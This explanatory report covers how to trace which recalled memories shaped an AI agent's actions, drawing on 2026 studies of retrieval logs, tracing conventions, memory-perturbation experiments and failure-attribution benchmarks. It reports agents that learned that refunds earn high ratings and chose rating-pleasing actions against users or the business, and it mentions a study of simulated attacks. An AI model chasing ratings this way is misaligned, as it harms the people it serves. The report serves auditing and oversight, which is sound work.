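# Tracing which recalled memories shaped an AI agent's actions

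## What does it mean for a recalled memory to shape an action?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks step by step using a large language model, which is trained on a vast body of text to predict how a text continues. The model reads a description of the situation and writes out what to do next, and the surrounding software then does it, for example by querying a database, editing a file or sending a payment. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one task to the next, so many agents have a memory store, an external collection of text records that the agent can search and add to across tasks. Before the model acts, the software selects some of these records and places them in the prompt, the text that the model reads.

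Companies already sell and use such agents. The AWS documentation page *Episodic memory strategy* describes a service that turns conversations into structured records and draws general lessons from them. ServiceNow's *AI agent learning* describes office-software agents that handle new cases using records of similar past cases and the feedback on them. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the retailer Rakuten gives its long-running agents memory so they avoid repeating past mistakes.

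Attribution is the task of linking an agent's action to the particular memories that shaped it. An engineer might need it to fix an agent's bad habit, or a customer to learn why a claim failed. An early difficulty is that "this memory shaped that action" can mean several things, which need different evidence.

### The agent loop

An agent with memory repeats four steps.

1. It observes: an input $x$ arrives, such as a user's message or the output of a tool.
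2. It retrieves: a search function $R$ looks through the memory store $M$, guided by $x$, and returns a few records, written $R(M, x)$.
3. It acts: the model reads $x$ together with those records and produces an action $a$. The symbol $\pi$, for "policy", stands for whatever turns the text in the prompt into an action.
4. It writes back: the system adds to the store, or revises it, in the light of what happened.

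Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, puts observing, retrieving and acting into one equation. Without Du's separate term for the agent's current goals, it reads

$$a = \pi(x, R(M, x)).$$

A companion equation covers the writing back:

$$M' = U(M, x, a, o, r),$$

where $M'$ is the new store, $o$ is what the environment returned after the action, $r$ is any score or rating, and $U$ is the update rule. In a well-designed system $U$ does more than append. It summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. Past actions determine what enters the store, and the store influences later actions, so one bad record can do damage for many steps, as Du points out.

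The equation for $a$ shows why attribution is hard. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the whole store from the part that the agent retrieves at a given moment. A store may hold thousands of records while the prompt contains five, and only those five can directly affect the current decision. (A record outside the prompt can still matter indirectly if it influenced an earlier action whose result went into one of the five.) But the five enter $\pi$ together, along with the user's message and the operator's standing instructions, and the output is a single action that doesn't show how much each input contributed.

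### Episodes and reflections

The records in a store come in two main forms. An episode records what the agent saw, did and obtained in one past task. AWS breaks each episode into a situation, an intent, an assessment, a justification and a reflection on that episode. Other systems keep something closer to the raw sequence of observations and actions.

A reflection is a short lesson or summary that a model writes from one or more episodes. Du gives the example of a customer-support agent that has processed hundreds of returns and condenses them into the rule that customers whose goods arrived damaged within seven days can have an express replacement. Luo and colleagues describe how such a lesson, once stored, becomes an entry separate from the run that produced it.

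That separation makes reflections easy to reuse, but it also makes them risky to trust. An episode records the conditions under which something worked, but a reflection may omit them. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model's unverified reflection can turn an accidental success into a standing rule, often with no remaining link to the episodes behind it.

### A refund for a late parcel

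Suppose a customer asks an online shop where a late parcel is. The shop's agent retrieves, among other things, a record of past cases in which it issued refunds and received high ratings. It then issues a refund, although the customer asked only for information. No tool fails, no error message appears, and the customer is probably pleased.

The refund case adapts an example that *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses to argue that attribution should not wait for a failure. Methods that search a failed run for the faulty step do not apply here because the run did not fail, although the shop lost money for no good reason. Qian and colleagues also tested a scoring method on eight recorded runs, but the refund case was not one of them, so any numbers given for it in this report are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

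The behaviour is realistic. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that accumulated experience, and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its conduct stayed stable until round 60, then abruptly collapsed. In the logs, they found that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and earned a high rating. They think the agent then adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings. The timing fits, but it doesn't show that this record, rather than something else the agent had stored by then, caused the change.

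Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback on them, and tested seven leading models of 2025 on these cases. In 71.8% of cases on average, models with the histories in the prompt chose actions that had scored well before but worked against the user or the business. Without memory, the figure was zero for every model. Adding an instruction to treat the memories as reference only, and to decide independently, lowered the average to 51.4%.

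This is strong evidence that the stored histories, taken together, caused the bad choices, but it doesn't show which record in a history did so, or which sentence in a record. The same gap exists when memory helps. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) reports gains on some subtasks from two memory systems, but cautions that these gains do not show that particular retrieved records produced them. Switching a whole memory system on and off can show the system's overall effect, but not whether one record influenced one refund, which is what the shop wants to know.

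### Chance in the model's output

A language model does not arrive at a refund the way a calculator arrives at a sum. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If $c$ is everything in the prompt and $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens that spell out the action, the probability of the whole action is a product:

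$$p(a \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

The equation $a = \pi(x, R(M, x))$ is shorthand. Luo and colleagues write $\pi$ as a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent samples one. Given the same prompt, the agent can therefore issue a refund on one run and send a tracking link on another.

A memory can therefore change an action's probability without determining whether the action occurs. For example, the agent might issue a refund with probability 0.7 when the record of well-rated refunds is in the prompt and 0.2 when it is not. The log of a single run contains only one sampled outcome, so a refund that happened because of the record looks the same as one that would have happened without it.

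### Four claims

With the loop and the sampling in view, "the memory shaped the refund" comes apart into four claims:

- The system retrieved the memory and put it in the prompt.
- The memory's content affected the action.
- The action would not have happened without the memory.
- The memory justified the action.

Retrieval is the easiest to establish because the software can log it, but it is far from enough to show that a memory influenced an action. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) judged that coding agents left unused between 51% and 80% of the relevant memories they received, depending on the memory system.

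The influence of a memory's content on an action is the difference it makes compared with a chosen alternative, and different alternatives can give different answers. Suppose deleting the record lowers the refund probability from 0.7 to 0.2, but blanking out only the rating leaves it at 0.7. Then the mention of earlier refunds was enough to keep the probability at 0.7, and the agent was not granting the refund to get a good rating. Anyone who reports that a memory had influence should say what they compared it with.

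A memory can also influence how an action is carried out, not only whether it occurs. For example, an agent might have issued a refund anyway, but a memory raised the amount from $10 to $40. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, uses separate terms for these cases. A memory *triggers* a step if it caused the step to happen. A step *depends on* a memory if the memory changed how the step went, such as the values passed to a payment tool. A step *used* a memory if the system supplied the memory to it, which does not imply that the memory had any influence.

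Whether an action would have happened without a memory depends on how one describes the action. For example, without the memory, an agent might still have issued a refund, but not a refund of $40.

Chance complicates that claim further. Suppose, using the same invented probabilities, that the agent serves each of 100 customers twice in parallel, once with the record in the prompt and once without it. About 70 customers receive refunds with the record and about 20 without it. If all 20 are among the 70, then 50 of the 70 refunds needed the record. If none of them are, all 70 did. So the chance that a given refund issued with the record would not have happened without it is between 5/7 (about 71%) and 100%. More ordinary reruns would give better estimates of the 0.7 and the 0.2, but they can't show where in that range the chance lies, because each run takes place either with the record or without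 it.

### Influence and support

Whether a memory justified an action is a separate question from whether it caused the action. Wang and colleagues write that "a false memory item can cause an action while supporting nothing." A memory supports an action to the degree that it gives a good reason for it, whether or not it affected what the agent did.

Influence and support call for different tests. One can test for influence by changing or removing the memory and observing what the agent then does. A third party judges support by reading the memory and the action and deciding whether the memory is a reason for the action. Wang and colleagues ask that this judge use a threshold fixed in advance, since people differ over how good a reason has to be. A memory can support an action even if the agent never read it, as when a page of company policy supports a refund but the agent never opened that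 page.

In the parcel case, it is true that past refunds earned high ratings, but that is no reason to refund a customer who asked where a parcel is. The memory influenced the refund without supporting it. A memory can also support an action without influencing it. Suppose another retrieved record confirms that the courier has lost this parcel, and the shop's policy is to refund lost parcels. The refund is now justified. But if the agent would have issued it just as readily without that record, because of the ratings, then the record did not influence the refund, and the next customer whose parcel is merely late will probably get one too.

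Under Wang and colleagues' definition of support, the judge assumes that the memory's content is true. A planted record stating that the shop refunds every late parcel would therefore count as support, because it would be an excellent reason if it were true. The survey handles falsehood separately, with labels for records that contradict or invalidate one another. In the everyday sense, a memory *justifies* an action only if it supports the action and is also true, or if the agent at least had good grounds to rely on it.

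### Who needs which claim

An engineer debugging the shop's agent mostly wants to know what would reduce needless refunds over the next thousand parcels. That is a question about influence, and the alternative to compare against is the repair she has in mind, either deleting the record or rewriting it to include the circumstances of the original refunds. Whether last Tuesday's refund would have happened anyway hardly matters to her. She also can't choose a repair from support alone, because even a sound memory may need rewording if the model keeps misapplying it.

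An auditor reviewing a past decision has to establish what the agent had in front of it and whether any of that was an adequate reason to pay out. Retrieval records and a careful judgement of support can answer much of this, but they cannot show that the ratings record caused the payment. Wang and colleagues consider an agent with tools and memory whose actions an auditor must later explain. They conclude that more detailed logging does not help, because no log contains what the agent would have done otherwise. They recommend spending the money on the ability to rerun decisions and on a protocol for judging support. Where reruns are impossible, the auditor can report what happened but should not claim what would have happened otherwise.

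The stakes are different for the person affected by the action. Suppose another customer's goods arrive broken, and the agent refuses her claim after retrieving a record that wrongly lists her as a serial claimant. She needs to know whether the record was true and a fair ground for refusal, and whether the refusal depended on it. If the agent would have refused her anyway, correcting the record won't get her claim approved. She can't learn either from a list of retrieved memories. The engineer's finding that such records make refusals more likely is more helpful, but it describes a group of cases like hers rather than the one decision she is contesting.

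## Does a memory in the retrieval log count as one the agent used?

A retrieval log records which memories the software selected, when, for which query and with what scores. It is easy to keep, and anyone investigating the late-parcel refund would start there. With a good log, an investigator can tell whether the record of well-rated refunds was in the model's prompt. How much more they can learn from it depends on how often agents ignore the memories in their prompts, and experiments from 2026 suggest that they often ignore some kinds.

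### What a useful entry holds

For the late parcel, an entry would give the time, the model and the query, which here is the customer's message: "Where is my parcel? It was due on Tuesday." It would then list what the search found. With invented values:

| Rank | Memory | Version | Score | Text | In the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M-212 | 1 | 0.88 | How to find a tracking link | Yes |
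| 2 | M-087 | 3 | 0.84 | Two late parcels refunded; both customers gave five stars | Yes |
| 3 | M-140 | 2 | 0.79 | Keep customers happy when a delivery is late | Yes |
| 4 | M-305 | 1 | 0.78 | Refund only if the courier confirms a loss | No |

Many memory systems turn the query and each record into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings, and compute the score by comparing the lists. The score therefore measures how closely a record resembles the customer's message, not how much it affected the reply, so M-212 may have had no effect on the reply even though it ranks first.

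The version number matters because a memory can be edited after the agent retrieves it. Suppose a staff member corrects M-087 on Wednesday, adding that the courier had lost both parcels. An investigator who looks up M-087 on Friday will find a sensible record and wonder why the agent misread it. She can use the version number to find the text the agent retrieved.

Even the right version may differ from the text the model received, because software often shortens records to fit the prompt. If M-087 had always mentioned the lost parcels, but only in a last sentence that the software cut off, the model would never have received the condition. So the entry should hold the exact text that went into the prompt. An investigator who has the complete prompt can also rule memories out. M-305 wasn't in it, so it can't have directly affected this decision.

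The row for M-305 is still worth keeping because it shows that the shop had a rule against refunds like this one, and that the search missed it by a hundredth of a point. An engineer who sees that might let four records into the prompt instead of three, or exempt policies from the ranking. A log of only the selected records would not show her that the rule was in the memory store.

### What tracing tools record

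OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for software to report what it does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, from OpenTelemetry, defines one span for retrieving information and another for calling a model. The retrieval span has fields for the query and the documents found, and each document should have an identifier and a relevance score. The model-call span has a field for the messages in the prompt, in the order the software sent them.

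Together these fields could hold most of the refund entry. But the query, the documents and the messages are all "opt-in", so a tool that follows the conventions leaves them out unless someone switches them on. This default helps protect customers' personal details, which prompts are likely to contain. A shop on the default settings can therefore learn that its agent searched a data store at 14:03, but not what the agent searched for or what it found. Even with everything switched on, the record can be incomplete, because the conventions let tools filter or truncate the messages, they don't call for a document's version, and the retrieval span has no field for candidates that were not selected.

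Fields made specifically for memory are newer. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software company TrueFoundry, Boyu Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. The conventions now cover memory operations, but in late August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. Wang adds that spans for an agent's steps appear only if the framework that runs the agent, or added tracing code, emits them.

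Latitude's *Memory*, the documentation of a commercial tracing tool, describes one use of the memory spans, which have separate operations for creating, updating, deleting and searching records, and fields for the store, the record, the search query and the contents. Latitude saves every write as a new version and links it to the session that made it, so an engineer can compare two versions of M-087 and open the conversation in which the wording changed. For each record, it also lists every read with the query that matched it. All of this depends on what the developer sends. If the contents are missing, Latitude can show that a record changed but not how. If search results arrive without identifiers, Latitude groups them together, and nobody can tell which record a read belongs to.

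However, a list of reads shows only which memories were delivered to the agent. M-087 could reach 500 conversations in a month and alter none of them. Wang and colleagues describe other tools for observing agents, including AgentOps and AgentTrace, as recording execution events without identifying what influenced an outcome. No retrieval or memory field in the OpenTelemetry conventions holds a measure of influence.

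### What ChatGPT shows its users

Users of consumer assistants cannot see these logs, but ChatGPT offers a partial substitute. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that when a reply uses personal context, a list called Sources may appear below it. The list can point to earlier conversations, stored memories, standing instructions, files and emails that "contributed to personalization". The user can open a source, mark it as relevant or not, and in some cases correct or delete it.

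OpenAI warns on its page that Sources may not show every factor behind a response, so a memory's absence from the list doesn't prove that it played no part. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026), which dates the feature to 5 May 2026, goes further than OpenAI and says readers can now see "exactly" what shaped an answer.

It is also unclear what a memory's presence on the list proves. "Contributed" is a causal word, but OpenAI does not explain how it decides that a source contributed. The list might contain whatever the software put in the prompt, whatever the model reported using, or whatever some measurement identified, and each would justify a different conclusion. Memory can also affect a reply indirectly. ChatGPT may use a remembered location or diet to word a web search, then draw on the pages that the search returns. A user who finds "vegetarian" under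 a list of restaurants learns that ChatGPT had that memory available, but not whether the list would have been different without it.

### Memories that never reach the prompt

An agent can fail in two ways when its store holds the right information. In a retrieval failure, the search does not bring the information to the model. In a utilisation failure, the model receives the information but does not use it properly. The M-305 row shows how a log can expose a retrieval failure directly.

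*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, by Yuan, Su and Yao, compared failures to retrieve memories with failures to use them. The study tested nine combinations of three ways of writing memories (raw chunks of conversation, extracted facts or summaries) and three ways of searching them (by meaning, by keyword, or by both with the results re-sorted). On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, average accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 77.2% depending on the search method, but varied by only three to eight points with the way of writing. Raw chunks, which need no model to write them, did as well as extracted facts and summaries, or better. Wrong answers resulted more often from failed retrieval than from failure to use the retrieved memories.

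That is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that coding agents left more than half of the relevant memories they received unused, because the two studies count different things. A question such as when a speaker moved house can only be answered from the conversation, so a model that receives the relevant passage is likely to use it. A coding agent often already knows how to do the job, and if it ignores a memory and still succeeds, a count of failures will miss the case. An engineer who wants better answers from a system like those tested on LoCoMo should probably improve the search first. The investigator's question of whether the agent used a memory it received remains open.

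### Altering what the agent recalls

One way to test use is to alter memories in the prompt and see whether the agent's performance changes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale. It compared what it calls raw experience, which consists of episodes (mostly from successful tasks), with condensed experience, which consists of reflections, or lessons for short. It calls an agent faithful to its experience if altering the experience significantly alters the agent's behaviour, which is close to what "influence" means here.

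They tested four published designs for agents that learn by storing experience:

- ExpeL collects episodes and lessons in advance and then leaves the store fixed.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet updates a compact set of heuristics, solution templates and code after each task, and also retrieves similar past problems with their answers.
- ReasoningBank stores only lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice.
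- G-Memory serves a team of agents that share both episodes and lessons.

The main experiments used ten models, ranging from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-4o. Further runs added Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The nine test environments were four sets of knowledge questions (HotpotQA, FEVER, GPQA-Diamond and the engineering part of MMLU-Pro), two sets of math problems (AIME 2024 and Game of 24), a simulated household (ALFWorld) and two web environments (WebArena and WebShop).

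Apart from deleting a block of memories altogether, Zhao and colleagues altered it in these ways:

| Change | Episodes | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the introductory line, delete the rest | Same |
| Shuffle | Put the steps of each episode in random order | Not tested |
| Corrupt | Not tested | Damage key words and phrases |
| Irrelevant | Substitute episodes from unrelated tasks | Substitute generic remarks, such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion" |
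| Filler | Not tested | Substitute meaningless symbols |

Each change tests a different kind of dependence. If an agent copies the order of steps in an old episode, it should do worse after a shuffle, even though every word is still there. If it follows the advice in a lesson, it should do worse when symbols replace the advice.

### Episodes mattered and lessons mostly did not

In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, where the agent sees episodes and lessons together, deleting the episodes cut performance substantially on most tasks. Emptying them or replacing them with unrelated ones had a similar effect. Doing the same to the lessons usually made little difference.

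The clearest figures come from tests of G-Memory on ALFWorld's 134 household tasks, using a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. With its memories intact, the team of agents completed 78.4% of the tasks (105). When Zhao and colleagues replaced the team's human-selected examples with unrelated ones, the rate fell to 47.8% (64 tasks). Emptying the agents' records of their own past runs lowered the rate by 6.8 points (nine tasks) from the 78.4% baseline. Replacing the lessons with symbols gave a rate of 77.6%, one task fewer than with memories intact.

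GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern in that environment. Shuffling the steps in the agents' own past runs lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 47.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in ExpeL scored 53 on HotpotQA with intact memories and between 47 and 56 under the various changes to the lessons. Among six Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones performed better overall but still depended far more on episodes than on lessons.

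The large drops are good evidence that episodes affected what the agents did. The shuffle is especially informative because it removes only the order and keeps nearly all the content. The drop after an irrelevant substitution is harder to interpret, because it may reflect both the loss of a helpful example and the harm from a misleading one.

Effects of a few points are hard to distinguish from noise, because a score near 50% on 100 questions would vary by about five points from one random set of questions to another. The corrupted lessons are also a weaker test than they sound. In the example that Zhao and colleagues print, error markers replace a few words, but the advice is still clear: look up an exact name when search results conflict. An agent that followed this damaged lesson might do just as well as before. The irrelevant and symbol-filled versions avoid this problem, and they also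 had little effect.

These results fit those of Shao and colleagues, whose agents made bad choices far more often when their prompts contained histories of past actions and feedback. Such histories are closer to episodes than to general lessons. In the refund entry, M-087 describes what happened in two earlier cases, while M-140 offers vague advice, so M-087 is more likely to have influenced the agent, other things being equal.

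### When deleting lessons hurts but scrambling them does not

The agents in those experiments might have ignored the lessons because they also had episodes, which were more useful. ReasoningBank can be used to check this explanation, because its agents receive lessons but no episodes.

Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four parts of WebArena: a shopping site, a content management system, a discussion forum and a map service. Deleting the lessons lowered the success rate on all four, but corrupting them, substituting irrelevant ones or filling the space with symbols caused only negligible losses, and sometimes slight gains. The drop after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the agent was using what the lessons said. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini 3 Pro also showed limited or inconsistent effects from such changes.

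The lessons helped, but their content hardly seemed to matter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as the style of the text or the presence of a block of text in that position. Perhaps a line introducing the text as relevant past experience makes the model work more carefully, whatever the text contains, but the experiment doesn't test this.

Suppose the shop's engineer deletes M-140, the advice to keep customers happy, to check its influence, and refunds become rarer. She might conclude that the agent had been acting on that advice. Before rewriting it, she should try a neutral sentence of similar length in its place. If refunds stay rare, the wording probably mattered. If they return to the old rate, the agent was responding to something other than the advice, and a better-worded lesson may not help.

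### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations for the weak effect of lessons, concerning the lessons themselves, the model and the task.

The lessons are often vague or don't fit the case. Zhao and colleagues collected WebArena tasks that ReasoningBank agents completed without lessons but failed with them. In most of these failures, the lesson distracted the agent from the user's request, the agent relied on an assumption about the site that no longer held, or the agent jumped to a conclusion and skipped a check. On the shopping site, distraction made up 45.2% of the cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 79.2% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

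In one of the printed cases, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. When it had lessons, the agent recalled advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible. It reported $2,126.32 for an order from October 2022, and the evaluator marked the task as failed. Without lessons, the agent opened an order, added $15.00 for shipping to the $350.42 subtotal and reported $365.42, which the evaluator marked as a success.

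Another printed example dates the $365.42 order to May 2023, so it can't be an order that the user cancelled in 2022. The run marked as a success seems to have answered about the wrong order. One wrongly marked run does not overturn results from hundreds of tasks, but the accuracy of a success rate depends on how accurately each run is judged.

The second explanation is that the model gives lessons little weight when it processes the prompt. To examine this, Zhao and colleagues divided ExpeL prompts into four segments: the standing instructions, the lessons, the episodes and the record of the current task so far. They then estimated how strongly each segment affected the model's output. Their starting point is the attention mechanism. Inside the model, each layer has several "heads", and each head assigns weights that determine how much one token draws on earlier ones. For head $h$ in layer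 $l$, the score is

$$I_{h,l} = A_{h,l}^{\top} \odot \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(Y \mid X)}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|.$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is the table of attention weights, $X$ is the prompt and $Y$ is the output. $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is higher the less probable the model finds $Y$. The fraction is a gradient: it measures how fast the loss changes when a weight changes slightly. The symbol $\odot$ means that one multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A prompt token therefore scores highly when the output draws on it heavily and a small change in that connection would noticeably alter the output's probability. For a segment $s$ with the set of tokens $T_s$, the score is the average over its tokens, after adding up their effects on all the output tokens:

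$$I^{(s)}_{h,l} = \frac{1}{|T_s|} \sum_{i \in T_s} \sum_{j \in Y} I_{h,l}[i,j].$$

This takes a lot of computation on long prompts, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it by measuring how sensitive the loss was to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.

On ALFWorld, lessons had low scores across the layers, whether or not someone had tampered with them, while episodes had moderate, steady scores. The record of the current task dominated the later layers. This pattern held for all the models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and agrees with the behavioural results.

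The scores are weaker evidence than the reruns. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but replacing an entire lesson is a large change. Averaging over a segment can also hide the effect of a short, important phrase among many unimportant words. Zhao and colleagues computed the scores just before the agent's final action, so if a lesson shaped the plan at the start, part of its effect might be attributed to the record of the current task.

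The third explanation is that some tasks don't require memory. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL on 100 questions from each of two more question sets, which ask the agent to combine facts from several sources. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Memories in the prompt | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62 | 48 |
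| Episodes emptied | 65 | 43 |
| Episodes shuffled | 63 | 46 |
| Episodes irrelevant | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons emptied | 63 | 47 |
| Lessons corrupted | 64 | 44 |
| Lessons irrelevant | 65 | 45 |
| Lessons replaced with symbols | 64 | 45 |

Even the episodes made little difference here. With every change, the score was slightly higher on 2WikiMultiHopQA and slightly lower on MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model could mostly answer the questions from what it had learned in training. A retrieval log of these runs would have listed relevant-looking memories for many questions, but the agent would have got about as many answers right without their contents.

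### What an unchanged success rate can hide

Most of these results compare success rates, which can stay the same while individual outcomes change. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks with its lessons and 60 with symbols in their place. The two sets of 60 could be identical or share as few as 20 tasks, so anywhere from none to 80 of the outcomes may have changed. Zhao and colleagues collected tasks that agents completed only without lessons, which suggests that some outcomes do change, although chance variation between runs may account for part of this. It is therefore safer to conclude that the lessons had little effect on average than that the agent ignored them.

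Even the outcome of each task may be too coarse a measure, because an agent can follow a lesson, take a different route and still finish the job. In the late-parcel case, if success means a satisfied customer, a run where the agent gives a refund and one where it sends a tracking link could both count as successes. A lesson could therefore double the number of needless refunds without changing the success rate. To detect this, the shop would have to compare the agent's actions, counting the refunds and adding up the amounts paid.

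Even these large effects don't show whether memory shaped a particular decision. In the G-Memory experiment, the team completed 105 household tasks with proper examples and 64 with irrelevant ones, so at least 41 tasks succeeded only with the proper examples. The team may have completed up to 64 of the 105 either way, and the totals don't show which ones. Zhao and colleagues also altered a whole block of memories at a time, so a drop in performance doesn't identify the episode responsible.

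For the refund, the log shows that M-087 was in the prompt and that M-305 was not. Zhao and colleagues' results make it more plausible that the agent responded to M-087 than to M-140, but they can't show that it responded to M-087 when this customer asked about this parcel.

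## Can the transcript, or the agent's own explanation, identify the memory?

The retrieval log shows that M-087, the record of two well-rated refunds, was in the prompt when the agent refunded the late parcel. The shop has two ways to investigate whether the agent acted on it, and neither needs a rerun. A person or another model can read the transcript and name the cause, or the shop can ask the agent, which may already have written out its reasons or cited a memory. Either method can produce a convincing account that is wrong.

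### What a reader of the transcript can't see

Like the log, the transcript doesn't show what the agent would have done without a particular record. Suppose the transcript contains M-087, then a remark by the agent that customers appreciate refunds, then the refund. A staff member who reads it might name M-087 as the cause, but the transcript could be the same if M-087 had made no difference.

Reading more transcripts doesn't solve the problem. If 85% of needless refunds followed the retrieval of M-087, that means little when 85% of all conversations retrieved it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) found the same problem in a set of simulated attacks on agents. In 84.9% of the successful attacks, the harmful text had reached the agent through a service's response, which makes services look like the dangerous route.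 But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the text that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, they found no clear difference between the routes. They propose that claims about what caused a failure should rest on reruns.

### Testing judges on planted errors

Measuring how often a reader names the right cause of a failure requires runs whose cause is already known. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) built 12,326 such runs for *Who&When Pro*, using 26 existing sets of test tasks in three formats, including text and video. They took a run in which an agent had succeeded, replayed it exactly up to a chosen step, planted one error there and let the agent continue until it failed. Everything before that step matches the successful run, so they know where the fault entered. A language model, called the judge, must then read the failed run and name the faulty step.

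Other groups have since tried judges on parts of the collection. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that reads the whole run at once with one that reads it step by step and decides after each step whether the error has occurred. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used both methods and a binary search, which repeatedly narrows the run to the half that contains the error. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) focused on ALFAgent, an agent that does household tasks in a text game.

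| Runs | Judge | Exact step named |
|---|---|---|
| 1,251 text runs (Jin and colleagues) | Random guess | 26% |
| The same runs | GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run at once | 33% |
| The same runs | GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 64% |
| 300 text runs (Deng and colleagues) | Three models, three ways of reading | 64–72% |
| 311 ALFAgent runs (Xu and Gao) | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 | 56–59% |

The groups used different models, samples and scoring rules, so it is hard to say why reading the whole run at once did so badly in one study and so well in another. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the same judges often came close to the error, within three steps in 87% to 93% of runs, but they chose the right category of error in only 24% to 28%. An investigator who wants to know why the agent issued a refund should worry more about the second figure.

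Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than real ones. In one ALFAgent run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there. A careful judge would compare the two steps, but Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that can't compare steps because it scores the words of each one separately. It found the planted error in all 311 ALFAgent runs and in 95% of 3,276 runs from another system. Xu and Gao couldn't tell whether the faulty steps state the mistake plainly or carry traces of how Liu and colleagues planted it.

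Xu and Gao then trained language models on the ALFAgent labels, and these judges scored almost 100%. But ALFAgent's process for planting errors leaves no written reasoning after the error, and the trained judges had come to rely on that absence. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning there, the trained judges' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while the untrained judges lost at most nine. A company that chooses a tracing tool by its benchmark score might therefore get one that only detects planted errors.

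Results vary on failures that arise naturally. Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 found the first faulty turn in 55% of 55 such failures from another collection, compared with 20% for a classifier that read one turn at a time. Long coding runs seem to be harder. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 identified the exact step in 22% of software engineering runs and came within three steps in 49%.

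### Mistakes that didn't change the outcome

For natural failures, the "right" answer is usually a label that an annotator chose by reading the run, so the label may have the same weakness as the judge. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested such labels against the agent's behaviour. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$, they define

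$$V(h_t) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid h_t), \qquad \Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t).$$

$V(h_t)$ is the chance that the agent succeeds if it continues from $h_t$ with its remaining steps. The estimate comes from restarting the agent at $h_t$ many times. $\Delta_t$ is how much of that chance the agent lost at step $t$.

One study measured how a coding agent's chance of success changed at each step of 47 failed runs, then asked four leading models to name the first mistake in each run. Of the 188 answers, 26 were "no mistake". The other 162 each named a step, but at 107 of those steps (66%) the agent's chance of success did not drop. Only seven answers identified the step with the largest drop. The two newest models also reported a mistake in eight out of ten runs that had succeeded. People may do no better. A human annotator with a software background labelled mistakes in some of the same runs,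 and the chance of success did not drop at five of the ten labelled steps that were tested.

The named step may have been harmful even if $V$ didn't drop there. $V$ depends on what this agent usually does next, so if the agent nearly always misreads a certain file, its chance of a good outcome is already low before it opens the file. A recalled memory can produce the same pattern. Suppose M-087 enters the prompt at step 2 and makes a refund almost certain, and the agent pays out at step 6. A judge who names step 6 has found the bad action, but the chance of a good outcome fell at step 2. Some small drops may also have been missed, because 16 restarts on each side of a step are too few to detect them reliably.

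Readers also tend to notice errors late. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed coding runs. In the median run, the decisive error came at step 7, and the first visible sign of failure came at about step 16. A reader who starts from the error message has to work back through around ten steps.

### From steps to memories

A single step may draw on five memories, so identifying the step still doesn't identify the memory. All of these tests also begin with a failed run, whereas the refund run ended with a satisfied customer.

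*VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, is more relevant to this question. A script used fixed rules to assign each of 231 logged failures to one of four stages of the memory process. For example, the search might have ranked the needed record too low, or the record might have reached the agent in a degraded form. Two model judges then labelled the same failures using the same written manual. They could read the text the agent had received, the original experience and excerpts from the run. One judge agreed with the script on 56% of the failures and the other on 44%, and the judges agreed with each other on 53%.

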